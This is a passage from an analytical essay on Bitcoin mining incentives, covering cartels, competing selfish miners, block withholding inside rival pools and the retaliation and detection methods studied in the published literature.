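Repeated dealing can also support honest mining. A commenter on Felten's post, who described economics as their field, objected that Eyal and Sirer analysed a one-off game even though the same miners meet every day and can retaliate. *Competing (Semi)-Selfish Miners in Bitcoin* (2019) finds that a coalition can sometimes punish a withholding miner by pushing that miner's revenue below its fair share, and suggests studying this as a repeated game. *An Eye for an Eye* (2019) derives a discount-factor condition for pools that infiltrate each other, which is a different kind of agreement.

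### Punishing defectors by refusing their blocks

Roughgarden (2020) argues in *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design for the Ethereum Blockchain* that large miner cartels are fragile. He was writing about transaction fees on Ethereum, which then used proof of work, rather than about block withholding. In his example, all miners agree to leave space in their blocks so that users have to bid more. A small miner has a reason to leave the cartel because it can earn more by filling its own blocks with the transactions the others left out, while the others continue to keep fees high.

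However, Roughgarden points out that if the remaining members have a majority of the hash power, they can refuse to build on any block that breaks the cartel's rules. The defector's blocks then go stale, and the defector earns nothing.

He found little evidence that Ethereum miners had ever done this, perhaps because they never needed to or because organising it was too complex. He also suggests that such punishment may always be detectable. If three 20 percent pools refused the blocks of a fourth, about 29 of its valid blocks would go stale each day. A commenter on *Where does the 33.33% threshold for selfish mining come from?* counted only 22 stale blocks in nine months across all of Bitcoin. The cartel couldn't punish the pool privately, because the pool loses its reward only if the whole network abandons its block.

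Detection matters because miners may fear that the currency's price would fall or that users would change the software to punish them. Roughgarden acknowledges that three attacks on the smaller currency Ethereum Classic had not significantly hurt its price, which is evidence against the price argument. He therefore only hypothesizes that miners rarely coordinate in ways that harm the network and require both short-term sacrifices and costly punishment.

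A withholding cartel requires such sacrifices, since its members lose income for the first 20 days and risk their first hidden block in every race. But leaving it is less attractive than leaving a fee cartel, because a miner who leaves in Roughgarden's example still benefits from the high fees, whereas a pool that leaves a withholding cartel becomes one of its victims. Roughgarden's argument therefore applies more strongly to secret cheating than to open departure.

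The two 20 percent pools couldn't punish each other by refusing blocks. A single 20 percent pool that tried to replace its former partner's latest block would have to find two blocks before anyone else found one, and would succeed only 4 percent of the time. Roughgarden notes that a variant called feather forking might work without a majority. A group using this variant announces that it will refuse certain blocks but gives up if the rest of the network gets too far ahead.

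### Whose consent a cartel needs

A few pool operators can start a cartel without asking the people who own the machines. Owners without their own full node have to rely on the operator to tell them which block is the latest, as The Block (2020) reported. But the owners can move their machines to another pool within minutes. If a sixth of the two pools' hash power moved to honest pools, the cartel's share would fall from 40 percent to the one-third threshold.

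The owners would have little financial reason to leave. In pools that share out actual block rewards, the cartel's members would earn more per machine than honest miners even during the first 20 days, when both would earn less than before. An owner who left on principle would therefore lose income unless enough others left too.

Pay-per-share pools have another problem, because their standard formula assumes that every block a pool finds will earn a reward. When difficulty falls, the formula requires the cartel's operators to pay 42 percent more per share, but they collect only 21 percent more. To avoid a loss, they would have to pay at least 15 percent less than the formula, which members could notice. Honest pools that used the formula would face a larger shortfall, because they would owe the same 42 percent increase while collecting less than before.

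Owners might still leave to protect the value of their machines and coins. In 2013, the developer Peter Todd invited large pools to try selfish mining, but explained that he mainly hoped to scare miners into joining smaller pools. Gavin Andresen promised to urge people to leave any large pool that tried it. Hacking Distributed's *Response to feedback on selfish mining* (2013) welcomed both reactions but argued that a currency shouldn't depend on its participants' good intentions.

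Owners who want to leave also need to know who writes their new pool's templates. b10c found the same faulty templates at AntPool, Braiins, Poolin, Binance Pool and Ultimus, and concluded that one entity operated all five. An owner who moved from one of these pools to another might still be working for the same operator.

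## When several groups withhold without a common plan

Two pools that each decide to withhold blocks without an agreement can't cheat each other as cartel partners can, because they have made no promises and have no joint gain to divide. But they also don't share their blocks, so each builds its own private branch and can make the other's blocks stale as easily as an outsider's.

Most research on this case assumes that in a tie, miners with no branch of their own split evenly between the competing branches. The figures below rest on the same assumption, which helps withholders more than the earlier assumption that they lose every tie. With an even split, a lone group using Eyal and Sirer's strategy needs 25 percent of the hash power to profit. Figures without a source are new calculations.

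### Three-way ties and cascades

Suppose pools A and B each have 20 percent of the hash power and are each hiding one block. An outsider publishes a block, and both pools publish theirs in reply, so three branches are now equally long. A and B each mine on their own block, while the outsiders' hash power splits equally among the three branches. A's block survives with probability 0.2 + 0.6/3, or 40 percent. If B had been hiding nothing, A's chance would have been 60 percent. The chance that the outsider's block survives also falls, from 40 to 20 percent.

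Longer branches can produce what Perešíni, Hladký and colleagues (2026), in *Selfish Mining in Multi-Attacker Scenarios*, call a cascading release, in which one group's publication triggers another's. For example:

1. A finds block A1 and hides it.
2. B doesn't know about A1. It finds B1 on top of the same public block and hides that.
3. B finds B2, A finds A2 and B finds B3. All of them stay hidden.
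4. An outsider finds H1 and publishes it.
5. A has two hidden blocks against one public block, so it publishes both. B is further ahead and releases only B1.
6. The public chain is now two blocks long, just one shorter than B's branch, so B publishes B2 and B3.

B's three blocks stay in the main chain, and the other three go stale. A loses both its blocks even though it followed the rule that guarantees a win when only one group withholds.

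*Blockchain Mining with Multiple Selfish Miners* describes a longer case in which the winning branch changes several times. One miner releases a branch that replaces the public chain and grows to seven blocks, and then a second miner publishes a branch of eight.

A second withholding group endangers the first but also helps it. A's hidden block is at risk when somebody publishes a rival, and B delays publishing the blocks it finds. If everyone else were honest, A would have a 20 percent chance of finding its second block before a rival appeared. With B hiding its blocks, only the outsiders' 60 percent of the hash power produces immediate rivals, so A's chance rises to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6), or 25 percent.

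### A game with two stable outcomes

Allowing private branches of any length makes the mathematics difficult, so *Competing (Semi)-Selfish Miners in Bitcoin* studies a simpler strategy called semi-selfish mining. A semi-selfish pool follows Eyal and Sirer's rules but never keeps a lead of more than two blocks. If it is two blocks ahead and finds another, it publishes its oldest hidden block. Two such pools can be in only nine situations, which is few enough to solve the model exactly.

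The simplification makes withholding less profitable. A lone semi-selfish pool needs 26.8 percent of the hash power to profit, or 38 percent if it loses every tie.

The paper then treats the choice as a game. Two pools each decide whether to mine honestly or semi-selfishly, and everyone else is honest. If both pools have 24 percent of the hash power, their shares of revenue are:

| | B mines honestly | B withholds |
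|---|---|---|
| A mines honestly | A 24.0%, B 24.0% | A 24.3%, B 23.1% |
| A withholds | A 23.1%, B 24.3% | A 24.7%, B 24.7% |

The game has two Nash equilibria, and both pools prefer the one in which they withhold. In that equilibrium, a pool that returned to honesty alone would reduce its revenue from 24.7 to 24.3 percent. In the other, both pools are honest and neither gains by withholding alone.

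The published figure for joint withholding is higher, at 25.9 percent, because of a counting error. When one pool is hiding two blocks and the other finds its first, the calculation credits the two hidden blocks immediately and again when the pool publishes them. The paper's printed reward rules count them once, but its published results can be reproduced exactly only with the double count. The paper reports that both outcomes are equilibria when each pool has roughly 20 to 27 percent of the hash power. With the error corrected, the range for equal pools is about 23 to 27 percent.

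Within that range, a pool's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. At 24 percent, a pool that withholds loses 0.93 percentage points if the other stays honest and gains 0.45 if the other withholds too. It should therefore withhold only if it is at least 68 percent sure that the other will. The required confidence falls towards zero as the pools approach 27 percent.

Pools could therefore coordinate without a shared private chain. They would need only a reason to expect each other to withhold, such as a public statement or a period in which one pool visibly withholds. *Competing (Semi)-Selfish Miners in Bitcoin* examines a version in which one pool commits to a strategy and the other responds. If the leader commits to withholding, the follower's best reply in this range is to withhold too. The follower doesn't need a message from the leader, since *Blockchain Mining with Multiple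 Selfish Miners* shows how a miner could estimate a rival withholder's size from the fraction of honest blocks that go stale.

Such an arrangement would be easier to sustain than the explicit agreements discussed earlier, since a pool that went back to honest mining would lose money even if nobody punished it. However, there are two equilibria partly because pools are limited to a weak strategy. If honest miners always break ties at random, a lone miner with more than 23.2 percent of the hash power can profit from the optimal strategy that Sapirshtein and colleagues computed. A 24 percent pool using this strategy could profit by withholding alone, so universal honesty would no longer be an equilibrium. Better strategies would probably also lower the size at which joint withholding becomes stable, so the range of sizes with two equilibria could move or shrink.

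### Better for everyone but not stable

Two pools may be unable to sustain withholding even when both gain from it. Suppose each has 22 percent of the hash power. If both use the semi-selfish strategy, each earns 22.1 percent of the revenue, slightly more than the 22 percent it would earn if everyone mined honestly. But a pool that returned to honest mining while the other continued would earn 22.4 percent. Each would therefore prefer to stop, and the only equilibrium is for everyone to mine honestly.

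For two pools of equal size, joint semi-selfish mining becomes better for both when each has about 21.8 percent of the hash power, but it becomes an equilibrium only at about 22.9 percent. This gap is easy to overlook because most simulations test only whether withholders earn more than their share of the hash power, not whether one of them could earn still more by stopping.

*Competing (Semi)-Selfish Miners in Bitcoin* extends the game to as many as eight equal pools and finds a threshold of about 11 percent each for eight. Its introduction describes the threshold as the level at which every pool does better if all withhold than if all mine honestly, but its formal definition is the level at which joint withholding is an equilibrium. The paper finds that both conditions hold at the thresholds it calculates. The double count may have made these thresholds too low, although *Blockchain Mining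 with Multiple Selfish Miners* also finds 11 percent for eight attackers, using the looser test of earning more than a fair share.

Eight pools of 11 percent together have 88 percent of the hash power. Even if they took every block from the remaining honest miners, each would get only 12.5 percent of the revenue. So the result describes a network in which nearly everybody withholds and the possible gain is small. It doesn't mean that an 11 percent pool in today's Bitcoin could profit by starting to withhold.

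### When a larger pool hits back

A pool that gains by withholding may lose that gain if others respond. In an example from *Competing (Semi)-Selfish Miners in Bitcoin*, one pool has 33 percent of the hash power and the other has 48 percent. The smaller pool raises its revenue to 35.5 percent by withholding alone. If the larger pool then withholds too, the smaller one falls to 28.8 percent, well below what it earned when both were honest. (The published figure is 29.4 percent, before correcting the double count.)

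The paper calls a group that can do this a penalising coalition. It has to meet three conditions:

- The original pool gains by withholding if nobody responds.
- Every member of the coalition earns more by taking part in the response than by staying out.
- The response leaves the original pool with less than it would earn if everyone were honest.

The condition on members is meant to make the threat credible, because they give up nothing by carrying it out. In the two-pool example, though, the threat can't deter the smaller pool. The larger pool earns 57.8 percent by withholding against an honest rival, so it would withhold whatever the smaller pool did. Once the larger pool withholds, the smaller one earns 28.8 percent by also withholding, compared with 26.8 percent by mining honestly.

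The same problem affects every two-pool case in this game. If the smaller pool is big enough to gain by withholding alone, the larger one is too.

Deterrence makes more sense if the punishers would otherwise be honest. The paper's maps for three pools include penalising coalitions in which a member has only 20 or 22 percent of the hash power, too little to profit from semi-selfish mining alone. Such a pool might withhold only after another pool had started. The paper uses the same kind of payoff calculation for these cases as for the two-pool game, so the double count may affect them too.

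### How the threshold falls as more groups withhold

In *A Simulation-Based Analysis of Multiplayer Selfish Mining*, Zhang, Zhang and Kemme (2020) estimated that when two independent groups use Eyal and Sirer's full strategy, each needs 21 percent of the hash power to earn more than its fair share. The balance between the groups also matters. According to Perešíni and colleagues, who summarise the results, a group loses heavily if it faces a larger withholder with 40 percent or more.

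*Blockchain Mining with Multiple Selfish Miners* uses both formulas and simulations, and varies how many blocks a group can collect before it must publish. For two equal groups, the threshold is 26.6 percent each if they publish as soon as they have two blocks, 21.5 percent with a limit of four blocks, and 20.6 percent with a limit of thirty, so most of the benefit comes from fairly short branches. With a limit of four, the threshold falls to 15.5 percent for four groups and 11 percent for eight.

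Groups just above these thresholds would have to wait a long time to profit from withholding. According to the paper, two groups with 22 percent each would need 51 difficulty adjustments, or 714 days, before they had earned more than they would have by mining honestly. Two groups with 33 percent each would need about 70 days.

Perešíni and colleagues ran the same test on Bitcoin's protocol and two alternatives that aim to make withholding less profitable:

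- Fruitchain puts transactions in "fruits", which are easier to find than blocks and earn rewards of their own. Miners then include the fruits in blocks. A miner whose block goes stale loses less, because blocks account for only part of the reward.
- Strongchain gives miners partial credit for near misses, meaning solutions that aren't quite good enough to be blocks. These also count towards the weight of a branch, so a minority that has found two lucky blocks can't outweigh the public branch as easily.

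In the simulation, a program picks a winner for each round at random, in proportion to hash power. The winner publishes or hides what it has found, and the other withholding groups respond to anything that becomes public. Each setting ran five times for 100,000 rounds. The researchers then looked for the smallest share of hash power at which a group's average revenue matched its fair share. With ties split evenly, the thresholds were:

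| Withholding groups | Bitcoin, each group | Bitcoin, all groups together | Strongchain, each group | Fruitchain, each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | not tested | 38% |
| 2 | 21% | 42% | 32% | 38% or 26% |
| 3 | 19% | 57% | 24% | 25% |
| 5 | 14% | 70% | 17% | 17% |
| 7 | 11% | 77% | 13% | 13% |

The published table gives a threshold of 38 percent for two groups on Fruitchain, but it also lists an improvement of five percentage points over Bitcoin, which would make the threshold 26 percent. The lower figure fits the rest of the column better. When a lone group loses every tie, the thresholds are 33 percent for Bitcoin, 38 percent for Fruitchain and 46 percent for Strongchain.

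Both alternatives protect much better against one group than against many. With seven groups, their advantage over Bitcoin shrinks to two percentage points. Perešíni and colleagues conclude that the thresholds remain considerably higher than Bitcoin's and that this makes collusion harder, but the simulated groups never collude. Two groups that shared a branch would act as one larger group, so the single-group threshold would apply to them.

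The simulation leaves out transaction fees, accidental forks and differences in network delay. It also gives every group the same fixed strategy, so it can't show whether a group would want to change its strategy after seeing what the others were doing.

### Would miners settle on withholding?

*SquirRL* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) lets miners choose from a wider range of moves. It uses deep reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its strategy by trial and error, to train several miners against each other.

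In their early results with several strategic miners, one that behaved honestly could still earn less than the honest miner. This happened because they had followed the usual assumption that withholding miners act after the honest miner has published, so the strategic miner had to move later. The same problem affects other models. The researchers changed the timing so that a strategic miner could imitate an honest one exactly and still have time to respond to new blocks.

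With two strategic miners, the best strategy for a lone withholder was not an equilibrium, because a learning miner facing it earned more with a different strategy than by copying it. With three learning miners, none did better than honest mining, even though the researchers had encouraged withholding by adding a bonus for hiding blocks during part of the training. In one run, where each miner had 17.3 percent of the hash power, a miner that became more aggressive soon lost revenue and went back to mining honestly.

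This is evidence against the idea that several pools would drift into withholding, but it doesn't rule out a stable outcome in which they all withhold. The miners with 17.3 percent each were below the 19 percent threshold that Perešíni and colleagues found for three groups, so it's unsurprising that they returned to honest mining. And if honest mining and withholding are both equilibria, miners that learn separately can settle on honest mining because none gains by being the only one to withhold. Hou and colleagues say their experiments suggest, but do not prove, that honest mining is an equilibrium for three or more strategic miners.

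A flexible small pool may also do better by opposing a withholder than by copying it. In one setting from *Blockchain Mining with Multiple Selfish Miners*, a pool faces a withholder with 34 percent of the hash power. The pool needs 29.4 percent to earn more than its fair share if it follows the same fixed strategy, but only about 2 percent if it adapts. A small pool achieves this mainly by mining honestly and, in a fork, staying on the public branch that contains its own blocks, which makes the withholder lose more ties.

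Outsiders could make joint withholding pointless by adopting the switching margin from *Decentralized Equilibrium for Bitcoin Mining*, which protects against any single miner with less than half the hash power. The protection extends to separate groups, because one miner who controlled them all could copy anything they did independently. If two groups together had less than half the hash power and the margin was large enough for their combined size, they couldn't both earn more than their fair share. The argument doesn't cover seven groups that together have 77 percent.

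### What a shared branch adds

To see what explicit collusion is worth, compare two 20 percent pools that share every hidden block with two that withhold separately. If both pairs use the semi-selfish strategy and ties split evenly, then of every 100 blocks that anyone finds:

| | Pools find | Pools keep | Outsiders find | Outsiders keep | Revenue per pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared 40% branch | 40 | 36.2 | 60 | 42.8 | 22.9% |
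| Two separate 20% branches | 40 | 28.8 | 60 | 45.2 | 19.4% |

Sharing turns the pools' small loss into a gain, mainly because they stop causing each other to lose blocks. They keep 7.4 more of their own blocks, while the outsiders lose only 2.4 more.

The difference is larger under Eyal and Sirer's full strategy, because a shared branch gets far ahead more often. The two pools would earn 52.6 percent of the revenue if they shared a branch, or 26.3 percent each. Separately, each would earn a little under 20 percent, since each is just below the 20.6 percent threshold in *Blockchain Mining with Multiple Selfish Miners*. With a shared branch, they would be ahead of honest mining after 25 days, whereas separately they would never catch up.

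Pools that could sustain withholding without an agreement still have a strong reason to make one. Two 24 percent pools earn 24.7 percent each by semi-selfish mining on separate branches. On a shared branch, the same strategy would earn them 28.9 percent each, and the full strategy would earn them 41.6 percent. To earn that much, they would have to tell each other about every hidden block and accept the risk of being cheated.

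## Withholding inside rival pools and the truce between them

To profit from hiding blocks from the whole network, a cartel needs a private branch and, if it loses ties, about a third of the hash power. A pool that infiltrates a rival needs neither, and it can profit at any size if no other pool is doing the same.

Figures without a source are new calculations. Unless stated otherwise, they are for pools that charge no fees and share out the rewards of the blocks they find, after difficulty has adjusted. A "point" is 1 percent of the network's hash power.

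### Infiltration step by step

Suppose pool A infiltrates pool B, using the method that Eyal describes:

1. A opens accounts at B, which accepts anyone.
2. B sends work to those accounts, and A passes it on to some of its own machines.
3. The machines find shares. A submits them, and B credits the accounts.
4. When one of the machines finds a full block, A discards it. (A couldn't claim the reward anyway, because the block is valid only with its payment to B.)
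5. B pays the accounts. A adds this money to its own block rewards and divides the total among all its members.
6. At the next adjustment, difficulty falls, because the infiltrating machines have added nothing to the chain.

The attack loses money until difficulty falls. Suppose pools A and B each have 30 percent of the hash power and A moves 5 points of its share into B. A's other machines earn 25 percent of the network's normal rewards and the machines in B earn 4.3 percent, for a total of 29.3 percent instead of 30. After about 15 days, difficulty falls by 5 percent and A's income rises to 30.8 percent. From about day 27, A has earned more in total than it would have by mining honestly.

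A may have another reason to attack before then. Its members' pay immediately drops by 2 percent, but B's members lose 14 percent. Eyal points out that a pool might accept a temporary loss to look better than a competitor and attract the competitor's miners.

Pool A has to carry out the attack with machines it owns or otherwise trusts. If it used an ordinary member's machines, that member could mine honestly for pool B and keep the pay, or might even be one of B's infiltrators. So a pool with a lot of hash power but few trusted machines can't do much infiltrating.

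### From sabotage to profit

Rosenfeld described two versions of the attack in 2011. In one, "sabotage", a member never submits a full block. Rosenfeld thought this harmed the pool but gave the attacker no direct benefit.

The other version, "lie in wait", is profitable even if difficulty doesn't fall. The attacker mines in many pools at once. When it finds a full block in one of them, it holds the block back for up to about five minutes and moves all its machines to that pool. Shares submitted there are worth more than usual because the pool is about to receive a reward. By Rosenfeld's approximation, an attacker with 10 percent of the hash power earns about 2.5 percent more this way than by honest mining.

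Courtois and Bahack showed in 2014 that withholding blocks from rival pools can be profitable if the attacker also mines for itself. In their example, a group with 20 percent of the hash power uses half its machines to infiltrate all the other pools and the other half to mine honestly in small pools of its own. They calculate that the group earns about 6 percent more per machine than other miners. This overstates the group's gain, because the attack also lowers the other miners' earnings. Compared with honest mining, the group earns 4.9 percent more.

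In a suspected attack in late 2013, a proxy pool allegedly passed on every share to the pool 50BTC except the winning ones. A better-documented case followed on June 13, 2014, when the pool Eligius reported that infiltrators had cost it about 300 bitcoins, the reward for 12 blocks at the time. Eligius stopped payment of 200 bitcoins to the attackers, who threatened to offer the same amount as a bounty for hacking the pool.

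People disagreed about the motive. Eligius said in its announcement that the attacker gained no direct benefit, and Eyal and Sirer called this kind of attack purely destructive. Courtois and Bahack believed that it was designed to make a profit, possibly by their own method. Eyal said it was unknown whether this was the classic attack or something more elaborate.

The attack on Eligius probably lost money. The twelve missing blocks would have lowered difficulty enough to give all miners together about 300 extra bitcoins. An attacker with a tenth of the network's mining power would have collected about 30 of them, far less than the 200 bitcoins in payouts that Eligius blocked. *Be Selfish and Avoid Dilemmas* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2017) reports that the attacker used only two accounts, which submitted no full blocks for a long time. A more careful attacker could have used many accounts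 and replaced them often.

### The Miner's Dilemma

Eyal's 2014 paper asks what happens when the victim can attack too. Let a and b be the hash power shares of pools A and B. A sends an amount x into B, and B sends y into A. The pools' income from their own blocks is:

R_A = (a − x)/(1 − x − y) and R_B = (b − y)/(1 − x − y)

The denominator is the hash power that still produces blocks. Each pool also receives pay from its infiltrators, and divides its total income among its own machines and the rival's infiltrators. Income per unit of hash power is therefore:

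r_A = (R_A + x × r_B)/(a + y) and r_B = (R_B + y × r_A)/(b + x)

Honest mining by everyone gives r = 1. In the example with two 30 percent pools, A's 5 points of infiltrators reduce r_B to 0.902. If each pool either sends 5 points or sends none, they earn these percentages of all revenue:

| | B doesn't infiltrate | B infiltrates |
|---|---|---|
| A doesn't infiltrate | A 30.0, B 30.0 | A 27.1, B 30.8 |
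| A infiltrates | A 30.8, B 27.1 | A 27.8, B 27.8 |

Pool A earns more by infiltrating B whether or not B infiltrates A, and the same is true for B. But if both infiltrate, both earn less than if neither did. The two bakers cutting their prices face the same problem, and *The Miner's Dilemma* is named after it. The lost revenue goes to the miners outside both pools, whose share rises from 40 to 44.4 percent.

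Eyal proves that there is a single equilibrium when the pools can choose how much hash power to send into each other. In this example, each pool sends 5.7 percentage points of the total hash power and earns 27.4 percent of the revenue. Eyal finds that a pool gains from such a contest only if it has more than half of all hash power. Under his formula for any number of equal pools, each pool loses less when there are more of them. With five pools of 15 percent each, every pool sends half a point into each of the others and loses 3.8 percent of its income.

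Pools compete every day, however, so each can threaten to retaliate. By the formula used earlier for cheating inside a cartel, the two 30 percent pools need a discount factor of only 0.27 to keep the truce, compared with 0.50 for the two 20 percent pools that withheld together. Even this figure overstates the temptation to attack, because an infiltrator loses money until the first difficulty adjustment and never profits if the victim notices and retaliates before then.

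Eyal notes that pools rarely report infiltration and suggests that they may have an implicit or explicit agreement not to attack each other. He argues that long attacks would be hard to hide because members would notice their lower pay. But the lack of reports could also mean that attacks are too small to notice, or that few operators own enough machines to make attacking worthwhile. Eyal considers any truce fragile, because a pool can attack anonymously and one defector could set off general retaliation.

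### Two pools against a third

Pools that keep the peace with each other could still attack somebody else. Suppose A and B have 30 percent each, and pool C has the remaining 40 percent. C does not retaliate. If A and B can each send 5 points into C, the results are:

| | A earns | B earns | C earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody infiltrates | 30.0 | 30.0 | 40.0 |
| Only A infiltrates | 31.0 | 31.6 | 37.4 |
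| A and B both infiltrate | 32.2 | 32.2 | 35.6 |

When only A attacks, B gains more than A does. All of B's machines benefit from the lower difficulty, while A gives up some of its own blocks and its infiltrators earn less than they would have by mining for A. Each pool would therefore prefer that the other carry out the attack.

Joining still pays B here, because its income rises from 31.6 to 32.2. The calculation behind this is simple. Moving a machine into C means accepting C's reduced pay, but it also lowers difficulty for all of B's other machines. B's first infiltrator is profitable if:

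infiltrators' fraction of C's apparent hash power < B's fraction of the hash power still producing blocks

With A's 5 points already in C, the left side is 11 percent and the right side is 32 percent. If nobody has infiltrated C yet, the left side is zero and even a tiny pool gains by sending a few machines there, so having every pool mine honestly isn't an equilibrium in Eyal's model.

Free riding is a bigger problem for smaller pools. Suppose pools A and B each have 20 percent of the hash power, pool C has 30 percent and honest miners have the rest. If A sends 5 percentage points of hash power into C to withhold blocks, B earns 21.1 percent of the rewards by doing nothing and 20.8 percent by sending 5 points too. B would do best to send only about 1.5 points.

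An agreement could make the attack on C more profitable. If the two 30 percent pools chose their best amounts independently, each would send about 6 points and earn 32.6 percent. If they agreed to send 15 points each, each would earn 33.7 percent. But B would then be tempted to send only 3.5 points, which would raise its income to 35.5 percent and cut A's to 31.0 percent. A could catch this more easily than a partner hiding a block, because many pools publish their hash rate and C's would be lower than expected.

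A and B have a majority in this example, so they could also refuse C's blocks and take all the revenue. Infiltration earns them much less, but it leaves no stale blocks for other miners to see.

### When the victim pays by the share

The calculations so far assume that C's members share the loss. If C instead pays a fixed price per share, its operator bears the whole loss and the infiltrators receive full pay. A and B would then each earn 33.3 percent by sending 5 points, while B would still earn only 31.6 percent if it stayed idle. Joining costs B nothing even before difficulty falls, so B has much less reason to free ride.

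Rosenfeld and later writers concluded that infiltrating such a pool doesn't raise the attacker's income. Doger and Ulukus show in *All-out Attack* that this is true only while difficulty is fixed. The best strategy is to send every machine into the victim pool and never submit a full block. The attacker loses almost nothing at first, and after difficulty adjusts its income rises from α to:

α/(1 − α)

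For an attacker with 20 percent of the hash power, that is 25 percent of normal rewards. A selfish miner could match this only by winning every tie. Honest miners gain just as much per machine, so the attacker gains an advantage over the pool operator but not over its other competitors.

The operator might run out of money before the attacker profits. With a block reward of 3.125 bitcoins, an attacker with 20 percent of the hash power would cost the operator 90 bitcoins a day. The reserve of 540 bitcoins calculated earlier for a pool with a 2 percent fee would last six days, but difficulty wouldn't adjust for 17.5 days. An attacker with 1 percent would cost the operator 4.5 bitcoins a day and could continue much longer, but would gain about 1 percent.

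### Releasing the hidden block during a fork

Kwon and colleagues proposed a way to get some value from the blocks that infiltrators normally throw away. In their fork-after-withholding attack, an infiltrator who finds a full block in the victim pool keeps it and waits:

- If a miner outside both pools publishes a block, the infiltrator immediately submits the hidden one to the victim pool. The pool publishes it, and the two blocks compete.
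- If an honest member of the victim pool finds a block, the infiltrator discards the hidden one.
- If the attacker's own honest machines find a block, the attacker publishes that and discards the hidden one.

If the withheld block wins the fork, the victim pool earns the reward and the attacker receives a share of it. If the block loses, the attacker is no worse off than if it had discarded it.

Suppose the attacker has hash power α, the victim has β without the infiltrators, and the attacker uses a fraction τ of its machines to infiltrate. Let c be the probability that the hidden block wins. The attacker's income is:

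(1 − τ)α/(1 − τα) + [β + cτα(1 − α − β)]/(1 − τα) × τα/(β + τα)

The first term is the attacker's income from its own blocks. The rest is the victim pool's income multiplied by the infiltrators' share of the pool. When c = 0, the formula gives the income from ordinary infiltration.

Kwon and colleagues calculate that when an attacker and a victim each have 20 percent of the network's hash power, the attacker earns 1.1 percent more than from honest mining if the hidden block always loses, 1.7 percent more if it wins half the time and 3.8 percent more if it always wins. Against four pools that together have half the network's hash power, the best possible gain is 4.6 percent, compared with 3.0 percent for ordinary infiltration.

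The victim pool's operator has a reason to publish the attacker's late block even after seeing the outsider's, because doing so gives the pool a chance of a reward and reduces its loss. Under per-share pay, though, Doger and Ulukus find that releasing the block doesn't benefit the attacker and can only save the operator a little money.

This version of the attack can also remove the dilemma. In ordinary infiltration, both pools lose because every discarded block helps the outsiders. But a hidden block that wins a fork replaces an outsider's block. If hidden blocks always win, the two effects cancel, and the outsiders earn their fair share whatever the two pools do. The pools then split a fixed total, so any gain for one is a loss for the other.

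Kwon and colleagues find that the larger pool wins this contest. For example, if the pools have 30 and 20 percent of the hash power and each infiltrates the other with the amount that maximizes its own earnings, the larger earns 30.8 percent of the rewards and the smaller 19.2. The larger pool can infiltrate its rival more heavily: its infiltrators make up about 42 percent of the smaller pool's apparent hash power, while the smaller pool's infiltrators make up only 25 percent of the larger's.

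In practice, hidden blocks can't always win, because the miner who found the competing block will keep working on it. As c falls, a pool needs a bigger size advantage to profit. Kwon and colleagues use the 2017 distribution of pools to estimate that c could reach at most 0.914 in a contest between F2Pool, with 20 percent of the hash power, and BitFury, with 10 percent. F2Pool would still win at that value.

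### Retaliation that restores peace

A large pool that expects to win a war has little reason to keep a truce. *An Eye for an Eye* studies how a smaller pool could still deter it. In its model, two pools play a repeated game, and at each stage they can keep the peace, infiltrate in the ordinary way or use fork-after-withholding.

The paper proposes a family of rules called Adaptive Retaliation Strategies. Both pools start in good standing, without attacking each other. A pool that attacks without provocation falls into bad standing, and its victim retaliates in the next stage. If the attacker accepts the punishment without retaliating, it regains good standing and peace returns. If it keeps attacking, so does the victim. If both pools break the rules in the same stage, both stop attacking.

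The victim first considers fork-after-withholding, which costs it less and may even be profitable. It uses this method only if the punishment is severe enough:

attacker's gain < K × attacker's loss from retaliation

The parameter K is at least 0 and less than 1, and a lower value requires a harsher punishment relative to the gain. If no amount of fork-after-withholding meets the condition, the victim uses ordinary infiltration, which does more damage because it wastes blocks. The victim then uses whichever amount is smaller, the one that would fully retaliate for the injury or the one that would maximize its own income.

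The rules form an equilibrium, even after a pool has broken the truce, if the discount factor is high enough that an attacker's loss in the next stage outweighs its immediate gain. The minimum discount factor is always below 1, but it rises with K and with the difference in size between the pools.

The paper tests this on the pools of January 2019, when BTC.com had about 25 percent of the hash power and AntPool had 15 percent. If BTC.com attacked with fork-after-withholding, AntPool would respond with ordinary infiltration, using 14 percent of its machines, and BTC.com would lose 1.9 percent over the two stages. If BTC.com attacked AntPool and three smaller pools at once and all four retaliated, it would lose 5.4 percent.

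A small pool can make a withholding war unprofitable for a large one, but only if it can identify its attacker, the attacker runs an open pool that the small pool can infiltrate in return, and the small pool has enough trusted machines. In one of the paper's examples, AntPool's preferred response would use 46 percent of its hash power, although ordinary infiltration would need much less. Closed pools are safe from this kind of retaliation, but the two in the 2019 data had only 3.1 and 1.3 percent of the network.

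Peace is also only one of many equilibria in the game, and another is for both pools to attack forever. The paper's payoffs assume that difficulty has already adjusted, even though it recommends short stages so that pools care about the next one. In stages shorter than the two weeks difficulty takes to adjust, an ordinary infiltrator would lose money from the start, which makes a truce easier to keep than it is in the model.

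### Noticing missing blocks and finding the culprit

A pool can calculate how many blocks it should have found from the number of shares it has received. When A sends 5 points into B, B should find about 743 blocks in the first difficulty period based on its shares, but it finds only about 637. Luck alone gives a standard deviation of about 27 blocks, so the shortfall is almost four standard deviations, and B should notice it within weeks.

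Small attacks are much harder to detect. *An Eye for an Eye* considers a pool with 20 percent of the hash power and an infiltrator with 0.5 percent. Over 2,000 blocks, the pool would find about 10 fewer than expected. Bad luck alone would produce a shortfall at least that large about 36 percent of the time.

The paper suggests looking only at shares from members who joined recently or have found unusually few full blocks. If this group had 0.5 percent of the network's hash power and mined honestly, it would have a 0.0045 percent chance of finding none of 2,000 blocks. But this calculation is misleading if the operator chose the members because they had found nothing. Most small miners in a large pool have never found a block, so an operator could easily assemble a group of honest miners who appear to be withholding blocks. Selecting members only by how recently they joined would avoid this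 problem.

Individual infiltrators are even harder to identify. Eyal suggests that an attacker could split its machines among accounts small enough to find an average of one block a year each, and replace the accounts every month. An honest account of that size has a 92 percent chance of finding no blocks in a month, so finding none does not show that an account is withholding. A would need about 2,600 such accounts to hide its 5 percentage points.

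Fork-after-withholding leaves more evidence than ordinary block withholding, because the victim pool publishes an unusual number of blocks that compete with others. The pool's operator can expel any account that submits a full block too late, but the attacker loses only that account, and outsiders see the forks coming from the victim pool.

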